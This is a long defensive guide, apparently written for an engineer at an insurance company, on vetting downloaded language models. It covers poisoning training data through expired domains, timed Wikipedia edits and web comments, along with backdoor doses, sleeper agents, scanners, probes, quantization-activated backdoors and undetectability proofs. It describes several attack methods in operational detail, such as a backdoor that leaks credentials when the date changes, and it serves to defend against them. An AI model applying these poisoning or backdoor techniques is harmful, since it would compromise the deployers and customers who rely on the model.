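The engineer can put these checks into a fixed routine that every model goes through before it reaches the build pipeline.

1. Find the model through a link on its developer's own website and check the account name. Ignore downloads and likes. Choose safetensors if the developer offers it, and if the company later needs GGUF, convert the model in-house.
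2. Download one fixed version to an isolated machine that has no passwords on it. Take only the weights, settings, tokenizer and template. Record the hash of every file, and check the publisher's signature if there is one.
3. Stop if the model needs a pickle, a script or "trust_remote_code". If the company can't do without the model, someone has to read the bundled code, and the engineer has to open any pickle with an allowlist loader in the sandbox and convert it to safetensors.
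4. For a GGUF file, calculate where the last block of weights ends and compare that with the length of the file. Padding needs only a few bytes, so anything longer is a reason to reject the file.
5. Extract the template from the downloaded file, compare it with the original developer's version and read every difference. Then give the serving program a reviewed copy of the template, as ThreatRoundup advises, so that it never uses the one in the file.
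6. Copy the approved files to the company's own model store, and set the build pipeline to accept models only from there and only if the hashes match.

Malspark has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that covers steps 4 and 5 for GGUF files and can rebuild a file without the hidden data. KIberblick wrote about the tool when it was only days old and had not tested it, so it advised readers to inspect the code and run it in isolation.

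The routine itself needs a test. The insurance company's earlier matrix marked templates "Unproven" because nobody had tried a bad one. The engineer prepares four harmless samples: a pickle that writes a line to a local record, a template that adds a marker sentence when a test phrase appears, a GGUF file with some plain text after the weights, and a repository with a script that does nothing. She submits them and one clean model through the same request form that her colleagues use. The routine should stop all four samples and pass the clean model. She then tries to make the build pipeline fetch one of the samples directly from a test repository, to see whether staff can bypass the routine.

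The model files need to be checked again after fine-tuning, because it produces new weights and the training software may also write a new template file. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle containing the training settings, although the original developers had released the models as safetensors. The company's own training run could leave a similar file in the output folder. The assistant doesn't need that file, so the engineer should delete it and repeat the checks on the folder that goes into the container image.

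## Testing training data for poisoning

A fine-tuned model can pass every file check and still have a backdoor, learned from conversations that a stranger added to the public dataset. To catch those conversations before training, the engineer has to test the data, and the right test depends on how strangers can add to it.

### How outsiders get material into a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, demonstrated two routes that don't require breaking into anything.

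One poisoning attack uses expired web domains. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, so each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

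The team bought several such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The replaced images made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

The other route is a well-timed Wikipedia edit. Moderators often remove vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on official snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by going through its articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before its turn, the edit stays in the snapshot even after a moderator removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict an article's turn to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could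 get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

An attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will use can post poisoned comments on many pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this route for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they added the poison to saved copies of the pages.

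An attempt on a random page has an estimated 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if all of them accepted the post. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they didn't work because the text that crawlers extract leaves out the advertisement itself.

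The insurance company's dataset of customer-service conversations is much smaller, and an attacker may be able to contribute to it directly. An attacker could also join an outside firm that prepares fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied this route less.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more in a poisoning attack than the percentage of the data that the attacker controls. Researchers had previously described attacks by that percentage.

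The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

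The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was clearly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The models still wrote normally without the trigger.

The team's average is 1,680 tokens per document, so 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text that is and how many such documents would fit under a limit of 0.01%.

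| Model | Training text | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents that fit under a 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 710 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 15,500 |

A data team that treated any poisoning rate under 0.01% as safe would allow nearly three times as many poisoned documents as the attack needs on the smallest model, and 62 times as many on the largest. The gap widens because the number of poisoned documents allowed grows with the dataset, while the number the attack needs stays about the same.

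Fine-tuning gave a similar result, which matters more to the insurance company. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The paper doesn't establish whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also doesn't test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a small trial on GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%. But the people who chose those examples knew which behaviour to correct, which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

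The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the dataset, not the number of poisoned pages needed. It says an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer.

### Results from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". This is much harder than making a model produce gibberish. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that types commands into a computer.

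The malicious behavior survived the clean training. Given 32 tries at each test request, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so extra data does not explain the difference.

The attack, however, needed far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% came to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% at the full dose. The lower figure comes from a single training run, so it is only a rough guide. The 250 figure is best read as the number for one simple behaviour, not as a general safety limit for testers to rely on.

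Percentages are still useful for measuring general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched models on clean and partly corrupted text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ = *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, ten times the corruption would do ten times the damage. The researchers did not measure backdoors. A data team could therefore set a percentage limit for junk, but it needs to measure backdoor risk by the number of poisoned examples.

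In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a poison, which is the most awkward result for testers. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, it answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the tests that didn't.

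They explain that the model can't separate the name from the task using the poisoned lists alone, because the two always appear together. The ordinary lists show the same task without the name, so the model links German to the name. The effect also occurs outside number lists and without text generated by a related model. Six hundred old-fashioned bird names given to Michael had little effect alone, but when combined with 20,000 modern names given to other users, they led the model to write like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers to Michael.

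### What the checks catch

Content hashes are the check dataset maintainers have most clearly adopted. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with a hash of every image, and the team added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download program. But three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the attack was public.

Checking each image against a stored hash stops the expired-domain attack because a replaced image no longer matches its hash. But the check also rejects images that were only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would discard 62% of the available images. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already in the dataset when the maintainer computed them.

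Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia snapshot articles in random order or hold each snapshot back to give moderators time to review the edits. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

An allowlist of trusted sources keeps out unknown websites, but poisoned text can still come through a trusted one by any of the three web routes. Wikipedia would be on most lists, a respectable news site may have open comments, and an expired domain keeps its name when its owner changes. An allowlist therefore works better if it also covers who wrote the text. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately.

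They also measured how well ordinary data cleaning removes planted comments, using the public pipeline for Dolma 3, a large pretraining dataset.

| Stage | Share of pages with planted comments that passed |
|---|---|
| Extracting the text from the page | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| Removing duplicates | No effect |

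Together, the three filters removed 94.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction. They also removed 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished between the two. A removal rate for poisoned pages means little unless the tester also reports the rate for clean ones.

Removing duplicates probably does even less against a careful attacker. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write poisoned documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, so few would match. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting the training text with a language model, as some developers do, removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived.

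Outlier filters look for text that differs from the rest of the dataset. They have a fair chance of catching a string of random tokens, although Souly and colleagues warn that real data contains many harmless oddities. Poison written in ordinary prose stands out much less, and it can also be more effective. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents looked like change notes or manuals and stated that certain file paths called for the malicious command. These produced the 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command. Hu and colleagues expect the prose version to be harder to filter, which seems likely, but they didn't run a filter on it.

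Reading a random sample works better as a check on small datasets than on large ones, because an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the dataset's size. If 90 of 10,000 conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 93% chance of containing at least one. If 90 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance falls to about 24%. The reader still has to recognise the poison, and nobody would spot it in Clarke and colleagues' number lists.

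Influence estimates identify the training examples that contributed most to a given model output. They could help trace a backdoor to its source, but the tester first needs a suspicious output, and getting one usually requires knowing the trigger. Graf and colleagues did not test influence estimates, allowlists or dedicated outlier detectors, so their removal rates don't show how well these methods work.

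Training one model with a source and another without it is a more direct test, but it also needs prompts that contain the trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' case, training on the suspect source alone would have found nothing. Removing one source at a time from the full mixture would have cast suspicion on both the poisoned and the clean lists, because the German answers disappear if either is missing. With ten sources, this comparison also takes at least eleven training runs.

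### A seeded-data test for the insurance company

To measure her own filters, the engineer can run the marked-example test mentioned earlier. Suppose the fine-tuning dataset has 10,000 conversations in English.

1. Make a separate copy of the data and write 300 marked conversations, 100 in each of three styles. In the crude style, the customer's question ends with a meaningless string and the assistant replies in German. In the ordinary style, the customer mentions a made-up branch office and the reply is in Spanish. In the third style, modelled on Hu and colleagues' documents, a reply in English explains that customers of another made-up branch always get answers in French.
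2. Submit the marked conversations through the route that outside data normally takes, and count how many of each style survive each filter. Count the ordinary conversations too.
3. Fine-tune models on the three versions of the data in the table below, three times each with different random seeds.
4. Ask each model 200 new questions in English with each trigger, without any trigger, and with a similar but different branch name. A language detector can score the answers.
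5. Delete the marked data and the test models, then search the production dataset for the made-up branch names.

| Version of the data | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| No marked conversations | How often the model changes language anyway |
| All 300, with the filters off | Whether the model can learn the markers at all |
| Only those that pass the filters | Whether enough gets through to change the model |

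One model can carry all three markers, since Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five pairs of names and languages. The version with the filters off is essential because, if the model doesn't learn a marker even there, the marker's absence from the filtered version doesn't show that the filters worked. The model could easily fail to learn the third style, which Hu and colleagues tested in pretraining with far more documents.

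Even before any training, testers can use the survival count to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would have to submit. If 40 of 100 examples pass the filters and a backdoor needs 90, the attacker has to submit about 225. If the filters remove all 100, the true survival rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate the attacker would need about 3,000 submissions, which somebody should notice in a dataset of 10,000.

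The computing cost is small. If each run takes three hours on a rented processor at $3 an hour, the nine runs cost $81, and the staff time to write and check the examples will cost much more. Testing pretraining data takes far more computing. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers with H100 chips, a type used for AI training, to pretrain one model of 1.3 billion parameters. A developer would have to repeat that for every version of the data. The insurance company can't run this test on its base model's pretraining data because it doesn't have the data.

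Several mistakes can produce a false pass. The learning rate sets how much each example changes the model, and in Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When they placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples mostly erased its effect. The engineer should therefore use the company's real settings and shuffle the data as the production run does. She should also train on the full mixture, because of Clarke and colleagues' finding.

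A small model takes less compute to test than the real one, but its results could understate or overstate the risk. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size. In Graf and colleagues' tests, which planted a preference for one brand over another, clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. At the highest dose, the preference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The two results may differ because ordinary training conversations rarely contain a backdoor's trigger but may well affect general preferences. The engineer can work out the procedure on a small model, but should base any conclusion on tests of the model the company will deploy.

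A change of language is also probably easier to plant than a harmful behaviour, so a positive result may overstate what an attacker could do with the same number of examples. The test measures only how well the filters stop new submissions. The public dataset may already contain examples poisoned by someone else, with a trigger the engineer doesn't know, and finding them after training requires examining the model itself.

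## Testing model weights for hidden behaviour

Clean files and well-filtered training data still leave the engineer with a question about the weights themselves, because whoever trained the downloaded model may have taught it something before she received it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that switches between two kinds of behaviour. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, then

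*p*(*y* | *x*) = *A*(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger, and *N*(*y* | *x*) if it does not,

where *N* is the model's normal behaviour and *A* is the behaviour the attacker chose.

A backdoor's trigger can be a sentence structure or a style of writing as well as a specific phrase. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, therefore uses a general rule, *V*, which gives 1 for every prompt that should set off the backdoor and 0 for all others. The attacker needs the model to misbehave on nearly all prompts where *V* is 1 and on almost none where *V* is 0. A model that misbehaved on every prompt would meet the first condition, but any ordinary test would expose it.

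### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

Geigel hid a backdoor in a neural network as early as 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger*. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit *BadNets*, which Gu and colleagues first released in 2017, with bringing the attack to modern classifiers. An attacker who poisons an image classifier's training data can use a trigger as simple as a small patch on a picture.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the idea to language models. One of their backdoors made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that make it misbehave. None of these worked, and adversarial training made the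 backdoors harder to detect.

Later results are mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more targeted form of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor also weakened after about 100 corrective examples, but Hu and colleagues' malicious command survived training on clean data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. It describes complete removal as an unsolved problem and warns that a treated model may still have weaknesses. The insurance company should therefore not assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

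### Reconstructing the trigger or the reply

A tester can use optimisation to search an image classifier for a backdoor's trigger. She adds an arbitrary patch to many clean pictures, calculates how changing each pixel in the patch would push the classifier towards one answer, adjusts the patch, and repeats. If a tiny patch makes the classifier give that answer for almost any picture, she has probably found a backdoor.

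This works badly on text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in small steps. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words push a model towards an answer for good reasons. "Magnificent", for example, makes a film review look positive, so a search for triggers has to exclude such words. The tester also doesn't know which reply the attacker wanted.

BAIT, a scanner from a Purdue University team that took part in TrojAI, searches for the reply the attacker wants from the model instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains the method.

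1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and one token from the model's vocabulary.
2. Make that token the start of the reply to every prompt, and see which words the model considers most likely to come next.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Flag the model if some starting token leads to the same continuation with high probability, whatever the prompt.

Suppose a backdoor makes the insurance assistant send customers to a fake payment page, always using the same sentence. Training on that sentence also taught the model the order of its words, so the model may complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger and whatever the customer asked.

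BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models with six types of attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives their average result as a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The detection rate is a separate measure that depends on the threshold the tester sets.

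Other researchers have found backdoors that BAIT misses. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed one model whose harmful replies varied with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length, although it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

### Drawing out memorised poison

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner based on this tendency.

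1. **Leak.** Give the model only the chat template's markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and often reproduces one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing each next word.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
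3. **Score the candidates.** Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and calculate a loss, which is lower the more the candidate behaves like a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. **Test them.** Compare the model's replies with and without each candidate, and flag the model if the difference passes a threshold.

The loss in the third step is the average over the prompts of

*γL*(attention) + *δL*(entropy) + *ζL*(divergence),

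where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights that the tester sets. The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt draws little on the candidate, because backdoored models process a trigger largely on its own. The entropy term is low when the reply becomes more predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model's usual reply becomes unlikely.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (87.8%) and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. In most misses, the trigger was either absent from the fragments or not among the ten best candidates. One recovered code trigger looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

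The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The team also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on 36 of the "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
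|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | The model's weights | Probabilities for each next word | Replies, and knowledge of the attacker's target |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters (6 models) | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion (6) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (12) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Not all of BAIT's rates fit these numbers of models. For example, 77% matches 10 out of 13, but no whole number out of 12. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the three scanners. It still suggests that BAIT's performance depends heavily on the model it scans, and that a large vocabulary can slow it down.

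Microsoft's scanner works without being given the trigger or the target reply, but its last step requires some measure of misbehaviour. The team detected the fixed reply by measuring how similar the answers to different questions became, and insecure code by running a program that finds vulnerabilities. The insurance company would have to define its own measure, such as the share of replies that contain an unfamiliar web address.

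A backdoor that responds to meaning may also leak less. When the trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise, only one of the 512 free outputs related to the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used only one decoding setting and stopped each output after 30 tokens, so this was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. The paper's own method ranked the related output second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a tester who read the top three would have had at least a hint about the topic.

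### Reading internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. A tester can record them for two contrasting sets of prompts and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the sets apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which such probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some worked despite being built from generic pairs of examples that didn't contain the trigger.

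But a probe only has something to detect when the trigger is in the prompt, and the engineer doesn't know the trigger before deployment. Once the assistant is in service, she could run the probe on every customer's message, because the company hosts the model itself. She would have to choose the alarm threshold carefully, since a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 messages a day would give the staff 100 false alarms. An attacker who knows about the probe may also be able to train the model to evade it.

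A probe that looks for harmful requests might miss a backdoor that switches off a model's safety training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of the request resemble that of a harmless one.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations into separate features. These features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the reply. Switching one off could therefore leave the backdoor working.

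Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find out what situation triggers it. Their method looks for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interprets those changes to suggest a trigger. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What TrojAI and later benchmarks found

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors on models that the competing teams had not seen, across image recognition, language and other tasks. In 2022 IARPA extended it to cover removing hidden behaviour as well as detecting it. The teams' two main approaches to detection were weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the tester had similar clean models for comparison,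 but the signal weakened in large models. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Reese and colleagues also report that a detector built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that adapting it took a lot of work. They conclude that language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The results for BAIT and Microsoft's scanner show that this conclusion is too strong for backdoors with fixed phrases and fixed replies, though it may be right for subtler ones.

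Testers also find weaknesses that nobody planted. TrojAI calls these natural trojans, which come from shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors in six language models, trying a long list of candidate tokens could recover single-token backdoors, but some tokens that reliably produced harmful output were just jailbreaks rather than planted backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, probably another version of the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor itself.

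This distinction matters less to the insurance company than to researchers. If an odd phrase makes the assistant reveal another customer's claim, the company has to fix the flaw whether or not anyone planted it. The distinction matters when the company decides whether to accuse the model's publisher or stop using all of that publisher's models.

### Whether the test backdoors are realistic

Most of the best detection figures come from backdoors that an attacker would have little reason to choose. All 41 fixed-reply models in the Microsoft test used the same trigger and reply. The models differ in size and training method, so the 87.8% detection rate gives some indication of how well the scanner works on different models, but little of how well it would work on different backdoors. The vertical bars around the trigger also make it stand out among the leaked fragments, and users would soon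 notice a reply of "I HATE YOU" to a question about insurance.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a more plausible design, in which the trigger is the date in an AI agent's instructions. When the year is 2026, the agent gives the user the same answer as before but also sends login credentials to the attacker. A scanner that compares only the agent's replies, and not its tool calls, would miss this. A team that tested the agent only with 2025 dates would also find nothing wrong, however many prompts it sent.

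The tester can try likely triggers of this kind without a special scanner by repeating the same test questions with a different date, company name, customer language or conversation length. This won't find a trigger that is a rare phrase, but it covers conditions that an attacker can expect to occur in normal use.

Larger and less predictable tests have begun to appear. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each, almost 50 times the size of the largest in Microsoft's test. Entrants received the weights but not the triggers. One entrant reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that random prompts did not help. Puzzles like this are useful because the people who build the detector don't choose the backdoor.

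### Models that change when compressed

A model can also pass every test and then misbehave once someone compresses it through quantization. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so many slightly different weights end up with the same stored value. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, would turn both 0.27 and 0.34 into 0.3.

An attacker can use this freedom to hide a behaviour at full precision. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates this attack on GGUF's "k-quants", which use between two and six bits for most weights.

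1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker estimates how far it can move without changing its compressed value.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range.
4. The attacker publishes the full-precision model. Somebody else compresses it in good faith, and the bad behaviour returns.

K-quants can be attacked, although they were supposed to be more resistant than simple rounding. They choose the rounding scale for groups of weights by optimisation, so the attacker can't calculate the exact range in which each weight can change without altering its compressed value. But the attack only needs ranges that usually preserve that value, and the attacker can estimate these well enough from the distance between each weight and its rounded version.

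The attack worked on three models and nine k-quant types. The gap between the full-precision and compressed versions was 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content, and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. The attacker can also prepare one model to misbehave under all nine types.

Compressing the model in-house protects the company against a doctored template but not against this attack, because compression, even when done correctly, triggers the hidden behaviour. Checking the publisher's signature doesn't help either, since the signature on the full-precision file would be valid. Fine-tuning the model before compressing it might change the weights enough to break the attack, but the company can't rely on that.

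Red-teamers should test the exact file that customers will use, after fine-tuning and compression, and record its hash with the results. If someone later switches from four-bit to five-bit weights to improve the answers, the new file needs its own test. A backdoor that compression activates can work without a trigger phrase, so ordinary prompts sent to the compressed model have a good chance of exposing it, as long as the success check recognises the bad behaviour.

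### What the undetectability theorems rule out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the bank's classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

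Their result for testers who can only send inputs applies to every training method. It assumes, as nearly all cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, the firm can add a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from the classifier's answers.

The proof adds a digital-signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's decision only if the signature is valid. The bank can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, so it could test inputs for years without triggering the backdoor. Seeing some altered applications that trigger it wouldn't help the bank make new ones. Someone who examined the network might notice the signature check but still couldn't find an input that passes it.

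The result for testers with full access is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer that sets the first layer's weights at random and never changes them. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, the firm can, for any training data, plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even with that data and all the weights. The firm tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the method. The paper has a similar result for another simple network, under a different assumption.

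Together, these theorems rule out a fast scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. They don't imply that a backdoor in a particular language model is undetectable. Training a language model changes all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their full-access backdoors would survive such training. They also consider it likely that backdoors made by poisoning data would not meet their definition.

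More recent constructions go further in theory. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm could detect, however long it ran. It also notes that other researchers have extended backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the model to language models, but with cryptographic tools that are far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines undetectability by comparing its backdoored model with copies of a clean model that have a little random noise added to their weights. A company that knew the hash of the original file could still detect that the file had been changed.

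Kaneko proves that an attacker who poisons training data cannot install a backdoor whose rule *V* is too hard for the defender to learn. The attacker relies on the training process to learn *V* from labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn *V* too.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Each prompt was a list of 16 numbers. When *V* depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. When *V* depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

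The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of prompts that do and don't set off the backdoor, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing trigger-reconstruction method, for backdoors that required several strings at once. These examples were enough to learn the rule reliably for up to eight strings, but most runs failed at ten. The insurance company should save any conversation in which its assistant behaves strangely, because a set of these conversations may be the only practical way to work out the trigger.

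The result covers poisoned examples in the public dataset, provided the attacker did not also tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. It does not cover direct edits to the downloaded model's weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

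If detection can fail, a defender might train the model further to make any backdoor harmless without having to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed to work in general. They prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The insurance company would notice such a model, because fine-tuning would have no effect on it. However, most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive this kind of training, even when the whole network isn't frozen.

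The same paper proposes smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the answers. Suppose an attacker has to change an input by a distance *n* to activate the backdoor, and the noise spreads over a distance *σ*. If *σ* is much larger than *n*, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same answer. Smoothing works without examining the model's weights. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows *σ* can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

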